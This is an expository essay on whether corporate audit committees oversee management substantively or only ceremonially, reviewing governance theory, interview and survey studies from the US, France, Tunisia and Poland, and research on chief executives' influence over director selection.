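# Substantive and ceremonial oversight by audit committees

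## What an audit committee does, and the difference between overseeing and ratifying

An audit committee is a group of a company's directors who oversee its financial reporting, its internal controls and the auditors who check both. The external auditor is an accounting firm that gives an opinion on the company's financial statements. Internal auditors are employees who test the company's controls and report to the committee, to management, or to both. Committee members are independent directors, meaning they do not work for the company and take no fee from it beyond their directors' pay. They meet a few times a year and learn much of what they know about the company from the executives whose work they oversee.

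That arrangement raises an old question about whether directors probe what executives tell them or simply agree to it. The answer matters outside accounting too. If a law required AI companies to have a board committee for the safety of their models, its members would also be part-time directors judging the work of full-time specialists.

*Audit Committee Members' Social Identities and Corporate Governance Roles* (Obermire, 2016) traces the idea of audit committees to the late 1930s, when cases such as the fraud at McKesson & Robbins raised doubts about whether external auditors were independent of management. In 1939 the New York Stock Exchange recommended that a committee of directors who were not officers of the company select the auditor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission made a similar recommendation a year later. Some companies followed these recommendations, but there was little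 agreement on what the committees should do. Their duties grew after a panel reported on audit committees in 1999, and again when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

### The committee's year

A US audit committee has at least three members, all of whom must be independent and financially literate. The company must name a member who is a financial expert or explain why it has none. Many other people attend meetings. *Audit Committees* (Brennan and Kirwan, 2015), a review of research on what these committees do in practice, lists chief executives, finance directors, other senior managers, heads of internal audit and external audit partners among those involved. In Tapestry Networks' *Audit committee leadership practices* (2024), one member said that 28 managers had come to his last meeting.

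The committee's calendar follows the company's financial reporting. Under the listing rules in the NYSE's *Text of the Proposed Rule Changes*, the committee must meet to review the quarterly and annual financial statements with management and the external auditor. It may meet by telephone but may not poll its members instead of meeting. Slides from the Center for Audit Quality (2024), a US body for the auditing profession, give the time allotted to a quarterly meeting as 2.73 hours. The committee also discusses the company's earnings releases. The rule allows it to do this in general terms, without seeing each release in advance, although Deloitte's *Audit committee oversight responsibilities* describes reviewing the releases as general practice.

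The committee does other work yearly or as needed. At least once a year it obtains a report from the external auditor on the auditor's quality controls and ties to the company, and it evaluates its own performance. It discusses the company's policies on risk. It holds private sessions with the external auditor and with internal audit. The NYSE justifies these sessions by saying they may reveal problems that joint meetings do not. The committee also reviews any difficulties the external auditor had during the audit, and may ask about corrections the auditor proposed but then dropped as immaterial.

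Under the rule, the committee's duties are mostly to "review" and "discuss". Management and the external auditor are responsible for the financial statements, and the committee's formal approvals mostly concern which auditor to hire, what to pay it, and which services it may provide. The rule gives the committee no formal veto over an accounting estimate that management and the auditor both accept. A committee that dislikes such an estimate can ask for more work, press for a different number, or take its doubts to the full board.

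The committee's legal powers come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and are codified in title 15 of the U.S. Code. The committee appoints the external auditor, sets its pay, oversees its work, and resolves disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. The auditor reports directly to the committee and must tell it which alternative accounting treatments the auditor has discussed with management and which one the auditor prefers. With a small exception, the committee approves in advance every service that the auditor sells to the company. It sets up procedures for complaints about accounting, including a confidential and anonymous route for employees. It may hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and the company must provide the money that the committee considers appropriate. Under the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, stock exchanges must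 refuse to list the securities of a company that does not comply.

### Ratification as a form of control

A committee can have all of these powers without using any of them. Oversight is substantive when the committee tests what management says and can change the outcome. It is ceremonial when the committee follows the expected procedures, such as meeting, asking questions and keeping minutes, without affecting what management does.

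People who suspect a board of passivity often point to how regularly it agrees with the executives. The economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen supply a reason for not counting agreement against it. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divide a decision into four steps:

- initiation, in which someone draws up a proposal;
- ratification, in which someone chooses which proposals go ahead;
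- implementation, in which someone carries them out;
- monitoring, in which someone measures performance and hands out rewards.

Fama and Jensen call initiating and implementing decisions "decision management", and ratifying and monitoring them "decision control". They hypothesize that organizations whose decision-makers do not bear most of the financial consequences survive by giving the two functions to different people. They find this pattern in large companies, professional partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, usually with some form of board at the top.

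On this view, a committee that approves what executives have drawn up is doing its job properly. Executives should write the proposals because they have what Fama and Jensen call specific information, detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on to others. A committee that drafted the accounts itself would probably do it worse, and would then be ratifying its own work.

Ratification in this sense is a choice, though, so the committee must have an alternative to approving. Fama and Jensen add that a board is not an effective control device unless it limits the discretion of individual top managers. A record of approvals cannot show whether it does, because the minutes record agreement whether managers bring proposals that will pass a careful committee or bring whatever they like to a docile one.

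The two companies differ in what would have happened to a bad proposal. For oversight to be substantive, the committee must have had a real possibility of refusing or changing the proposal, and must have known enough to see when to do so. Directors with every legal power who cannot see the weak point in an estimate will approve good and bad estimates alike. So will directors who see the weak point but owe their seats to the chief executive and want to keep them. Ratification is ceremonial only where refusal or change was not a real possibility, whether because the directors knew too little or because they were afraid.

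Fama and Jensen are fairly relaxed about both problems. They expect a board to draw on what managers know about one another, and a footnote cites an accounting textbook that describes the audit committee as a point of contact between the board, the auditors and the executives. They also suspect that chief executives who seem to dominate their companies are more often good at working with the control system than at suppressing it. But their argument is that companies without real decision control should eventually lose out in the competition to survive. That is little help in judging a particular committee this year, since a company can go a long time with a weak one before anything goes wrong.

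### Four accounts of what the committee is for

Whether we expect an audit committee's oversight to be substantive or ceremonial depends partly on what we think the committee is for. Accounting researchers had mostly assumed that audit committees exist to monitor managers. In *Form versus Substance*, Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2008) urged them to consider other explanations too, and Obermire applies the resulting four theories to audit committees: agency theory, institutional theory, managerial hegemony and resource dependence. These theories are about organizations in general, but each implies something about what a visitor would see in a committee meeting. Suppose management presents its estimate of how much customers will fail to pay, and a low estimate would raise the year's profit.

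Agency theory begins with the gap between the people who own a large company and the people who run it. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, credit Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means with first documenting that gap, in 1932. Berle and Means worried chiefly about managers enriching themselves at the company's expense, and looked to the law for a remedy. In 1976, Jensen and William Meckling were more concerned with managers' perquisites and put more trust in private remedies such as financial incentives. In both versions, the audit committee watches the managers on the shareholders' behalf, and it should press hardest on the bad-debt estimate because management gains from a low one. If the theory is right, members would ask the external auditor where the figure falls within the reasonable range, return to the subject once management had left the room, and sometimes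 get the figure changed. Brennan and Kirwan think this account overstates what committees can do. They prefer the word "oversight" to "monitoring" because it is weaker, and they blame the stronger word for unrealistic public expectations.

Institutional theory holds that organizations adopt structures because the people around them regard those structures as proper. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that this conformity brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the structure improves the work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, so organizations keep the formal structure while doing the work as practical needs dictate, and few people look closely at whether the two match. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Inspection also becomes ceremonial, because a serious inspection would imply that somebody might be incompetent or acting in bad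 faith.

Meyer and Rowan, whose prominent examples include schools and hospitals, expected efficiency to matter more where customers can easily judge the product. An audit committee seems more like a school than a factory. Its product is the absence of misstatements, and outsiders can rarely tell whether there were any to prevent. If institutional theory is right, the committee has a charter and agenda like those of other companies, and it receives the bad-debt estimate on schedule with the usual slide. Members ask questions that any committee might ask, the finance director answers them, and the estimate is the same as if the committee had never met.

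Managerial hegemony is a blunter account, in which the committee exists because regulators insist on it and management controls it. An observer might not be able to tell this from institutional ceremony until a member presses hard. If everyone sincerely trusts the process, an awkward question about bad debts causes embarrassment and perhaps a muddled reply. But if management is in control, the chief executive answers for the auditor, the follow-up is left off the next agenda, and the member may not serve another term. Who chose the members is weaker evidence of management control than it seems, because Fama and Jensen regard it as natural for executives to nominate outside directors when a company's internal controls work well.

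In resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in 1978, directors supply things the company needs, such as advice and contacts, and the committee is management's partner. The conversation about bad debts would turn to how other companies collect overdue accounts, or how lenders will react to the figure. The estimate might well improve as a result, but the discussion would still fall short of substantive oversight if nobody had tested management's reasons for the original number.

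External auditors seem to value both monitoring and help. Obermire describes a 2007 experiment in which Jeffrey Cohen and co-authors found that auditors planned more testing when they believed a board was weak in either role, and less when they believed it was strong in both. The experiment measured auditors' beliefs about boards rather than what boards do. The four accounts are also compatible. Mark Beasley and co-authors found signs of both monitoring and ceremony when they interviewed committee members, and a single committee could easily study the auditor's independence with care but approve the bad-debt estimate with little scrutiny.

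### Three hard cases

An audit committee may agree with management at every meeting for years because the finance director and the external auditor settle each problem before the papers go out. Whether its oversight is substantive depends on why they settled and on whose terms. If the finance director gave way because she expected the committee to side with the auditor, the committee changed the outcome without having to speak, and its oversight was substantive. Yves Gendron and Jean Bédard, whose work Brennan and Kirwan review, found that committee members did not have to arbitrate difficult disputes. The members attributed this to the committee's power, which they believed forced the parties to reach a conclusion in private. They may be right, although committee members have an interest in believing this.

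If the auditor gave way instead, perhaps to keep the client, the meeting would look the same. The law requires the auditor to report the alternative treatments it has discussed with management, so a committee that reads the report can still ask why the auditor's preferred treatment was rejected and reopen the matter. If the committee never hears of the disagreement, it has failed to get the knowledge that oversight requires, even if the settlement was sensible.

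If an audit committee asks many questions but changes nothing, that is weak evidence of whether it is overseeing or ratifying, because members are expected to ask questions and management's figures may have been right. It is better to consider whether the questions could have exposed a problem. A member who asks whether the bad-debt estimate is prudent, and is told that it is, has tested nothing. Another member might ask how last year's estimate compared with what customers actually failed to pay, and check the answer with internal audit. This tests the estimate even if it stays the same, provided the committee would have delayed the accounts over a bad answer.

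Some audit committees refuse management only once in ten years. The refusal shows that the members could refuse, at least at that time and on that subject. Executives lose little when a committee stops the external auditor from taking on a minor consulting job, so rejecting a method of booking revenue on which the chief executive's bonus depended is much better evidence of power. If the auditor had already threatened to withhold its opinion, however, the committee may only have followed the auditor. One serious refusal could explain the years of agreement after it, if executives remembered it and brought better proposals. It could also have been the work of a chair who has since retired. Judging those later years would still require finding out what the members knew when they agreed.

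### Spira's case for ceremony

Spira's *Ceremonies of Governance* (1999) suggests that ceremony, treated so far as a failure, can be useful to a company. Large UK companies had widely set up audit committees despite little evidence that they worked. Drawing on the accounts of committee chairs and members, finance directors, and internal and external auditors, Spira suggested that the ceremony itself might explain the committees' popularity. In her account, a visible concern for good governance comforts investors and lenders. It also supports the company's standing as a legitimate business, which helps it obtain the resources it needs to survive and grow. She treated these benefits as separate from any substantive work the committees might also do. For listed US companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act now offers a simpler explanation of why the committees exist, but they can comfort investors and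 lenders whether or not they are voluntary.

Meyer and Rowan had gone further in defending ceremony in general. They held that the confidence it produces is "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit themselves to a structure also work informally behind it to keep things running. A finance director who has to present the accounts to directors every quarter may well prepare them more carefully, even if no director ever asks a hard question. The meeting is then no longer purely ceremonial, because it has affected what management does.

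Brennan and Kirwan complain that Spira partly contradicts herself when she observes that even passive committees strengthen governance in practice. The complaint seems too strong, since a meeting held for show can have unplanned effects. Brennan and Kirwan also report that Gendron and his co-authors, who had some sympathy with Spira's view, concluded from their research that audit committee meetings were "not mere rituals".

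A more serious difficulty is that the comfort can benefit the company without benefiting those it reassures. Spira interviewed people who worked in or around the committees, not the investors and lenders whose reassurance is central to the argument. A company gains from reassuring a lender whether or not its committee does any work. But if the lender charges a lower rate because the borrower has an audit committee, and that committee would have agreed to any set of accounts, the lender has taken on a risk it isn't paid for.

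## How researchers study closed meetings, and what they found overall

Outsiders have little evidence of whether a company's audit committee does any work, because companies publish the members' names and the number of meetings but not the minutes. Many researchers have relied on these public facts, comparing the make-up of committees with the quality of the accounts. Brennan and Kirwan complain that these researchers sometimes infer causes without understanding what happens in between. For example, if companies with accountants on the committee make fewer errors, the accountants may have caught the errors, or careful companies may be more likely to appoint accountants.

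Researchers would learn more by watching the meetings, but companies seldom allow it. Compernolle and Richard (2009), in *The “Generalized Other” or How to Make its Voice Heard*, thought direct observation was the best way to learn how the committees of France's largest listed companies worked, but confidentiality kept them out of the meetings. The private conversations around the meetings were even harder to observe, since people have them in order to talk without others present. The researchers interviewed the participants instead.

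Most researchers who want to know what happens inside an audit committee ask the people who attend its meetings. Of the 20 studies that Brennan and Kirwan reviewed, seven used questionnaires, six used interviews, five were case studies built on interviews, and one combined a questionnaire with a focus group. Only one analyzed documents. These proportions do not describe audit committee research as a whole, because Brennan and Kirwan chose studies of committees at work.

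### Four kinds of evidence

Committee members know things that nobody else does, such as why they let a question drop. An interviewer can ask them for an example and then press for details. But when a researcher asks members whether their committee works, they are assessing their own work, and even honest members may judge it too kindly. They probably remember the quarter in which they delayed the accounts better than the many in which they approved them in ten minutes.

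Similar assurances appear in public. *Are audit committees in a better position now?* (2025), a report by the British accounting body ICAEW on its own conference, quotes the chair of a forum for audit committee chairs, who warned against treating corporate collapses as the norm and called them "very much the extremes". He is probably right that collapses are rare, but passive committees could be much more common, because most companies with a passive committee never collapse.

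Auditors' answers in Poland provide a partial check on committee members' accounts. Dobija (2019), in *Institutionalizing Corporate Governance Reforms in Poland*, asked external auditors how often they met audit committees. The most common answer was four times a year for companies in the Warsaw exchange's stock indices, and between zero and two for smaller companies. Committee members in an earlier study by Dobija had said they met the auditor at least four times a year on average. Some members may have exaggerated, but the two groups did not necessarily come from the same companies, and members of busy committees may be more willing to talk about them. If members do overstate something as easy to count as meetings, we should be even more careful with their accounts of how hard they pressed management.

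External auditors and executives can correct some of this. An audit partner can compare many committees, and a finance director knows what the committee never heard about. But both have their own interests. Auditors want to seem independent of management and able to settle difficult questions without help, and both groups may regard a committee that presses them as a nuisance. One auditor told Compernolle and Richard how awkward it would be if the committee asked why he had said yes to the company, though asking such questions is close to the committee's purpose. Someone with that attitude may describe good oversight as interference. Testimony from auditors and executives deserves more weight when it embarrasses them, as when auditors admit that management has a large say in hiring them.

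Researchers can reach more people with surveys than with interviews, and can relate one answer to another. Wilbanks, Hermanson and Sharma, in *Audit Committee Oversight of Fraud Risk*, surveyed 134 members of US audit committees about their ties to executives and their committees' efforts against fraudulent reporting. Personal ties to the chief executive were associated with less committee activity. Interviews might have missed this, since few directors would say that friendship had made them lenient. But survey answers are still self-reports, and researchers can't ask respondents to a questionnaire what they meant. A member who ticks a box for "reviewed internal controls" may have spent an afternoon on them or glanced at a slide. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about specific practices, as in *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting*, which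 gives examples of more substantive and more ceremonial ones.

Minutes do not depend on what people remember years later, but the company writes them, and directors who know that a court may read them have a reason to record awkward exchanges briefly. Minutes also miss much of the committee's work, which Compernolle and Richard divide into a preparatory stage, the formal meeting, and a concluding stage in which the chair reports to the board. The minutes cover only the meeting, and the participants may have settled the hard questions before it began. Companies' published reports on their committees are even less revealing. Brennan and Kirwan describe a 2013 project by the UK's Financial Reporting Council whose examples showed the value of words such as "examined" in place of "reviewed", but a shareholder cannot tell from the verb what the committee did.

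Companies usually don't have a frank assessment of their own governance on file either. Cunningham, Hayne and colleagues looked for people who could explain how companies evaluate their governance, and considered directors on governance committees, company lawyers and secretaries, and heads of internal audit. They noted that earlier researchers had interviewed governance committee members and found no systematic evaluation, because those committees did little more than oversee the board's review of itself.

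Every method depends on other people's willingness to help. Dobija contacted auditors who had signed opinions on selected companies' accounts for 2011. Only fifteen agreed to talk, and they would not show her their private files. If the people with the most to hide refuse most often, the published studies describe better committees than average. Researchers also tend to let interviewees check the record. Compernolle and Richard sent interviewees their transcripts, and Dobija showed the auditors a draft report. Checking catches errors, but it also lets people withdraw candid remarks.

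### What American directors said

For *The Audit Committee Oversight Process*, Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2009) interviewed 42 audit committee members at US public companies to study the activities that link a committee's inputs, such as its members' expertise, to the resulting financial reporting. They asked about six areas of this work and compared the answers with agency theory, which predicts monitoring, and institutional theory, which predicts ceremony.

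Many of the members said they tried to monitor financial reporting effectively and avoid serving on ceremonial committees. But Beasley and colleagues found both substantive monitoring and ceremonial action in each of the six areas, and concluded that neither theory fully explained the results.

According to the interviews, members did not simply probe the accounts and approve everything else without thought, so regulators have no obvious set of neglected duties to concentrate on. The interviews also don't show whether every committee does some things well and others for show, or whether some committees do nearly everything well and others almost nothing. The difference matters a great deal to investors, because only in the second case could they avoid the problem by choosing the right company.

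The members' wish to avoid ceremonial committees is also limited evidence of substantive oversight. It shows what they wanted when they joined, but a director can want to monitor management and lack the knowledge or power to do it. The wish does count against the cruder version of managerial hegemony, in which executives fill the committee with people who are content with a ceremonial role.

Beasley and colleagues found that many answers varied with the member and the company. The differences were particularly notable between members with and without accounting expertise, and between those who joined the committee before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

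Both differences are hard to interpret. An accountant and a retired marketing executive could describe the same meeting differently, because the accountant would notice which questions management had avoided. A difference in answers may therefore reflect what the members noticed as well as what their committees did. Members who joined after the Act had also served for less time than those who joined before it. Their answers may have differed because companies recruited them under stricter rules, or because they had not yet grown used to the company and its executives. A single round of interviews cannot easily separate these explanations. Researchers would have to interview the newer members again some years later to see whether their answers had changed.

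In a response printed in the same journal issue as the study, *Discussion of "The Audit Committee Oversight Process"*, Gendron (2009) argued for openness in accounting research and called for qualitative studies of governance "in action". According to Dobija, he also suggested that researchers can use several theories at once to describe the same reality. On this view, it is unsurprising that neither agency theory nor institutional theory accounts for everything the 42 members said.

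This description seems right, but it makes the theories harder to test. If every mix of monitoring and ceremony fits some combination of theories, no set of interviews could count against them. It would be more useful to learn when committees monitor and when their oversight is ceremonial, which requires comparing committees that face different pressures.

The 2002 law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX), was one such pressure. In *The effectiveness of SOX regulation*, Cohen, Hayes and colleagues (2013) asked 22 experienced directors of US companies about its effects. The directors thought the audit committee's monitoring had improved, and they credited greater diligence and the Act's requirements on financial expertise and internal control. They thought that making chief executives certify the accounts had led people throughout the reporting hierarchy to take more care, though at considerable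 cost. They also said that internal auditors had gained a wider role and higher status.

The same directors complained that committees and external auditors had become formalistic in deciding on accounting policies, to guard against lawsuits. Some worried that companies had pursued financial expertise at the expense of knowledge of law or financial markets, and so had lost some of the business sense needed for accounting judgments. They also thought that boards were concentrating on the risk of misreporting and neglecting strategy.

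The praise and the first complaint may have a common cause. A director who fears a lawsuit has reason to study the accounts more closely and to build up a record of doing so. Both take up meeting time and produce documents, and an outsider who sees only the documents will find it hard to tell the two apart. This could explain why Beasley and colleagues found substance and ceremony together so often. The directors may also have been biased, since they were praising their own work and complaining about a law that had given them more of it.

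### Where auditors and directors differ

US auditors broadly agree that audit committees have become more diligent. Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright published two studies, in 2002 and 2010, of auditors' dealings with boards and committees. According to Dobija's summary, auditors in the later study described committees as more active and better resourced than the earlier study had found them before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. More recently, researchers interviewed 21 audit partners from the four largest US accounting firms, with an average of 26.8 years' experience. The partners generally saw committees as more diligent, independent and technically capable than in earlier eras, according to a summary in the American Accounting Association's *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process Revisited*.

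Auditors have less reason than directors to flatter the committee, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that members now work harder. It is less clear whether the extra work has given the committee control. The 22 directors gave different accounts of the committee's role in resolving accounting disputes, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to differing interpretations of the law. The audit partners said auditors typically resolve contentious issues with management before the committee hears about them. They also thought the chief executive or finance director often had the most "actual influence" over hiring and firing the auditor, although the law gives that decision to the committee.

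The directors' and auditors' accounts do not strictly contradict each other. Directors see the disputes that reach them, and can sincerely believe that their authority settled the rest. The auditors are better witnesses on this point because they were present when the rest were settled. It also seems reasonable to give their remark about hiring more weight than the directors' general satisfaction, because the remark is unflattering to the auditors themselves. It suggests that they owe their jobs to the people whose financial statements they check. Even so, the audit partners were describing their perceptions, and they may overrate the finance director's influence because they deal with the finance director far more often than with the committee.

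US auditors must now describe in their reports the "critical audit matters", roughly the parts of the audit that called for the most difficult judgments. The partners also said that this requirement had increased their discussions with committees, but that committees sometimes pushed to limit the wording to protect sensitive information. A committee that argues with the auditor over wording is clearly not passive, but it may be helping management to keep something quiet, perhaps for good commercial reasons. Researchers who count arguments with auditors as a sign of substantive oversight would need to ask which side the committee took.

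### France, Tunisia and Poland

Most research on how audit committees work in practice comes from English-speaking countries, where companies have dispersed shareholders and a single board. Studies of other systems also find a mix of substantive and ceremonial oversight, although the balance varies.

Compernolle and Richard interviewed 27 people who attended committee meetings at companies in the CAC 40, the main index of the Paris stock exchange: eight external auditors, eight independent directors (half of them committee chairs), four finance directors and seven heads of internal audit. They argue that a committee tends to begin as "contrived collegiality", the education sociologist Andy Hargreaves's term for collaboration that is imposed, takes place at fixed times and on fixed subjects, and has a result that everyone knows in advance.

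One external auditor said in an interview that his audit committee meetings ran strictly from 1:30 to 3:30, though a proper technical discussion would take an afternoon or a day. A head of internal audit estimated that regulatory duties almost dictated two thirds of the subjects the committee discussed. Auditors and finance staff work together throughout the year, and the same external auditor said that the company's finance team disliked raising technical debates in front of the committee, in case badly informed members contradicted what the team and the auditors had agreed. Keeping these debates out of the meeting can leave a committee with nothing to object to.

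Some committees move beyond this stage, and Compernolle and Richard give most of the credit to the chair. One chair regularly had lunch alone with the external auditor. The head of internal audit also came to his home two or three times a year, before committee meetings, to talk for two hours or more. A finance director at another company sometimes had coffee with his committee's chair to get an independent view. As trust grew, executives and auditors began to ask for these conversations. Another chair said that building this trust took time and some continuity in the committee's membership.

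Even then, the directors mostly suggested changes and rarely demanded them. Compernolle and Richard think suggestions can be effective because of what the social psychologist George Herbert Mead called the "generalized other", the expectations of other people that a person has absorbed. A finance director who has learned what the committee dislikes may correct the papers in advance, which makes the oversight substantive even when the meeting is dull. But the chair's friendly lunches could make oversight less substantive. Directors told the researchers that they needed good relations to get information, and a chair who has spent years building them may hesitate to spoil them over one estimate. The interviews show that trust helped people talk, but they are less informative about what the chairs did when talking failed.

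Oussii, Klibi and Ouertani (2019), in *Audit committee role*, interviewed 33 people who attended committee meetings at Tunisian listed companies. They found that the committees lacked the means to achieve their legal objectives, which made their work likely to be "ceremonial" or "symbolic". The chair's most significant effects came through informal meetings and conversations. The overall verdict is harsher than in France, but conversations outside the meeting seem to matter for oversight in both countries. The Tunisian result also fits a less cynical explanation of ceremony than a wish to deceive investors. Members who want to monitor management but lack the means may be able to do little more than follow procedure.

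The Polish evidence is also discouraging. Polish companies have a board of executives and a separate board of outsiders who supervise them. A 2009 law required an audit committee only where the supervisory board had more than five members, and more companies used the exemption than formed a committee. Dobija interviewed her fifteen auditors in 2012, before Parliament tightened the rules in 2017. They described their meetings with committees as passive and mainly informative, with limited discussion of specific issues. One said that auditors often asked for information or action and got no response. On average, they attributed 70 percent of the influence over the choice of auditor to management and 30 percent to the supervisory board. Dobija concludes that companies adopted committees under legal pressure and then let them become increasingly ceremonial.

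Yet the same auditors said that committees were getting better at monitoring. They praised independent members for their inquisitive questions and thought highly of members who represented investment funds. Many Polish companies have a dominant shareholder. If that shareholder is a fund with its own people on the supervisory board, it can watch management directly, so a passive audit committee may not harm it much. Small shareholders, whom the law protected weakly, were at greater risk.

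The American and Polish results may differ partly because of who was interviewed, as well as because of national systems. Beasley and colleagues interviewed committee members, Dobija interviewed auditors, and the French and Tunisian researchers interviewed a mixture of people who attended the meetings. Comparing Polish auditors with American ones is fairer. Both groups said that management had the most influence over who audited the company. But the Polish auditors made only some use of information about a company's governance when planning an audit, and none when testing or reviewing. Dobija reports that US and British auditors relied on it far more at every stage. The choice of interviewees is less likely to explain that difference, though fifteen volunteers is a small sample. The comparison suggests that committees did matter less in Poland at the time, and that management's influence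 over the auditor is a problem in stronger systems too.

### Whether the picture has changed since 2024

Recent research gives little reason to think the basic pattern has changed. In *Navigating knowledge and ignorance in the boardroom*, Couchoux (2024) studied styles of oversight by interviewing 21 members of Canadian audit committees about how they understood and carried out the extra duties regulators had given them since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The study takes a social constructivist view of expertise, roughly as something people establish in their dealings with one another, whereas boards usually treat it as a qualification that a director either has or lacks. If Couchoux's approach is right, committees that satisfy every rule about financial experts could still differ a good deal in how they handle what their members do not understand.

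That problem may be growing as committees take on new subjects. The US audit partners said that cybersecurity had become a major focus, but that committees often knew little about it and relied on the auditors to educate them. The partners may overstate how much they teach committees, but a committee that learns a subject from its auditor is poorly placed to judge how well the auditor has handled it.

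Informal contact seems to have become more common, or at least more respectable. The audit partners reported more frequent conversations with committee chairs outside the formal meetings. *2025 Conversations With Audit Committee Chairs* (2026), published by the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, reports that chairs regularly stressed the value of calls before meetings, private sessions and other discussions. They said these built trust and avoided surprises in the meetings. An early warning gives a chair time to prepare better questions. But if the chair and the auditor have dealt with every surprise beforehand, the other members may see only a smooth presentation, even though they share responsibility for approving the accounts. The chairs may also have emphasized good relations with auditors because they were talking to the auditors' regulator.

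In Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report 2025* (2025), a majority of the committee members surveyed wanted to make their meetings more effective. The two improvements they favored most were better presentations and more discussion or engagement from members. These answers are more critical than we would expect from people who tend to describe themselves favorably, although the complaint about presentations is mostly about other people's work.

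Auditors provide the clearest evidence of continuity. In Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright's 2010 study, they said committees had become more diligent, but management still had the most influence over whether to keep the auditor. The partners in the newer study said much the same on both points. None of these researchers followed the same committees over time, so they could have missed a slow increase in committees' real power. But experienced audit partners would probably have noticed a large shift since 2010, and they would have had good reason to mention it if management no longer influenced their hiring.

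## Choosing the members when the chief executive is powerful

A director can pass every legal test of independence and still owe the seat to the chief executive. The reforms that came with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act keep chief executives off the nominating committee, the independent directors who propose new board members. But a chief executive can still suggest candidates and may be an old friend of the directors on the committee. Audit committee members recruited this way may be inclined to believe management from the start, and may later need the chief executive's goodwill to stay on the board or rise within it.

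### Who suggests the candidates

Since 2003, the SEC has required companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. If a chief executive asks a search firm to evaluate someone and the firm then recommends that person, the company must list both as sources. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2023), in *Searching For Directors*, checked the filings for 20,746 independent directors who joined boards from 2010 onwards and found a source for only 5,330, about a quarter. Of those 5,330, search firms had recommended 44 percent, sitting independent directors 30 percent, and chief executives 15 percent.

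Chief executives probably pick a larger share of independent directors than companies disclose. Ferri and colleagues found some evidence of this, and a company has little reason to disclose that its chief executive picked an independent director. Even among directors recommended by search firms, about a quarter already had a direct connection to the board, and in 70 percent of those cases the connection was to the chief executive.

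Directors recommended by the chief executive drew more opposing votes from shareholders than those recommended by independent directors. They had not drawn unusual opposition on other boards, so they were probably not just agreeable by temperament. They also gained more committee seats and chairs over three years than directors found by search firms. Ferri and colleagues interpret these findings as support for the idea that chief executives recruit loyal directors. The findings also suggest that loyalty may be rewarded. But shareholders might vote against directors simply because they know who recommended them, and boards may promote directors because they are good at the job.

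Interviews suggest that this influence is common. Clune, Hermanson and colleagues (2014), in *The Nominating Committee Process*, interviewed 20 members of US nominating committees and found that chief executives' influence ranged from very little to near total control. Many of these committee members had personal or professional ties to the chief executive. Nearly all the committees looked for "chemistry" in a candidate. This is reasonable in a group that has to work together, but it could also exclude someone who would make meetings uncomfortable.

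Cohen and colleagues interviewed 22 directors about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues (2023) report in *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* that 73 percent of these directors said chief executives influenced the choice of audit committee members. Beasley and colleagues had found that 40 percent of the audit committee nominees in their interviews had significant earlier contact with management.

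A chief executive who doesn't get the directors they wanted may still influence which committees directors sit on and who leads them. *The Governance Committee Process for U.S. Publicly Traded Firms* draws on interviews with 20 members and chairs of the committees that make these assignments, and identifies heavy involvement by the chief executive as a threat to their work. Bedford and colleagues report that half of the governance committee members in these interviews said chief executives were often heavily involved in selecting committee chairs. In a dissertation at Emory University, Kim found that directors with financial ties to a company received substantially more committee work when the chief executive helped assign it. The law now keeps such directors off audit committees, but it doesn't stop a chief executive from favoring one independent director over another.

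A chief executive's influence over nominations can improve the committee, for example when the chief executive suggests a retired audit partner known for stubbornness. Evidence of influence therefore does not prove harm. Evidence on whom companies with powerful chief executives appoint is more informative.

### Which experts join the committee

Bedford and colleagues studied 21,039 company-years at US listed companies between 2006 and 2017. They scored each chief executive's power by giving one point for each of twelve characteristics. Some concern formal position and ownership, such as chairing the board, having founded the company, or owning more shares than the median chief executive. Others cover experience and prestige, including a degree from an elite university. The last three measure professional, educational and other social ties to members of the nominating committee, because the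 researchers expected chief executives to influence appointments through friends once the law had stopped them from doing so directly.

They then counted the committee members who had prepared or audited a public company's accounts. The legal definition of a financial expert is broader, so a company can satisfy it without appointing anyone with this experience. Companies with a chief executive at the 75th percentile of power were 23 percent less likely to appoint such an accounting expert than those with one at the 25th percentile. The average chance was 13 percent, so this is a difference of about three percentage points. An expert was also 3.9 percent less likely, in relative terms, to chair the committee. Many powerful chief executives still have accounting experts on their audit committees.

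Companies with powerful chief executives tended to have fewer audit committee experts who were experienced, had high status (more directorships and elite degrees), or lacked social ties to the chief executive. If a rule requires the committee to have an expert, a company can comply by choosing one who is unlikely to question management closely.

Bedford and colleagues also looked for effects on companies' accounts by measuring discretionary accruals, roughly the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment, such as estimates of bad debts. At companies with powerful chief executives and weak accounting experts on the audit committee, higher discretionary accruals were associated with a greater chance of matching analysts' profit forecasts or beating them by a cent or less. Where the chief executive was powerful but the experts were strong, the association was not statistically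 significant. This fits the idea that strong experts restrain chief executives, but a significant result in one group and an insignificant result in another do not by themselves show that the groups differ.

### Friends and former colleagues

Social ties can also weaken a committee whose members are all formally independent. In *The audit committee*, Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014) studied US listed companies from 2004 to 2008. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2014), they used a commercial database of directors' careers to find three kinds of tie between chief executives and committee members: shared employers or boards, the same university, and friendships, which they identified through voluntary, non-professional activities. Almost 40 percent of about 2,000 companies had audit committees with social ties to the chief executive, and nearly half the committee members at those companies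 had such ties (CPA Practice Advisor, 2014).

Companies whose committees had friendship ties with the chief executive bought fewer audit services and managed their earnings more. Their external auditors were also less likely to warn that the company might not survive, or to report weaknesses in its internal controls. The earnings management makes it less likely that these companies received fewer warnings simply because they were healthier. Oversight did not seem to suffer when the ties came from what Bruynseels and Cardinaels call "advice networks", which are closer to professional contacts.

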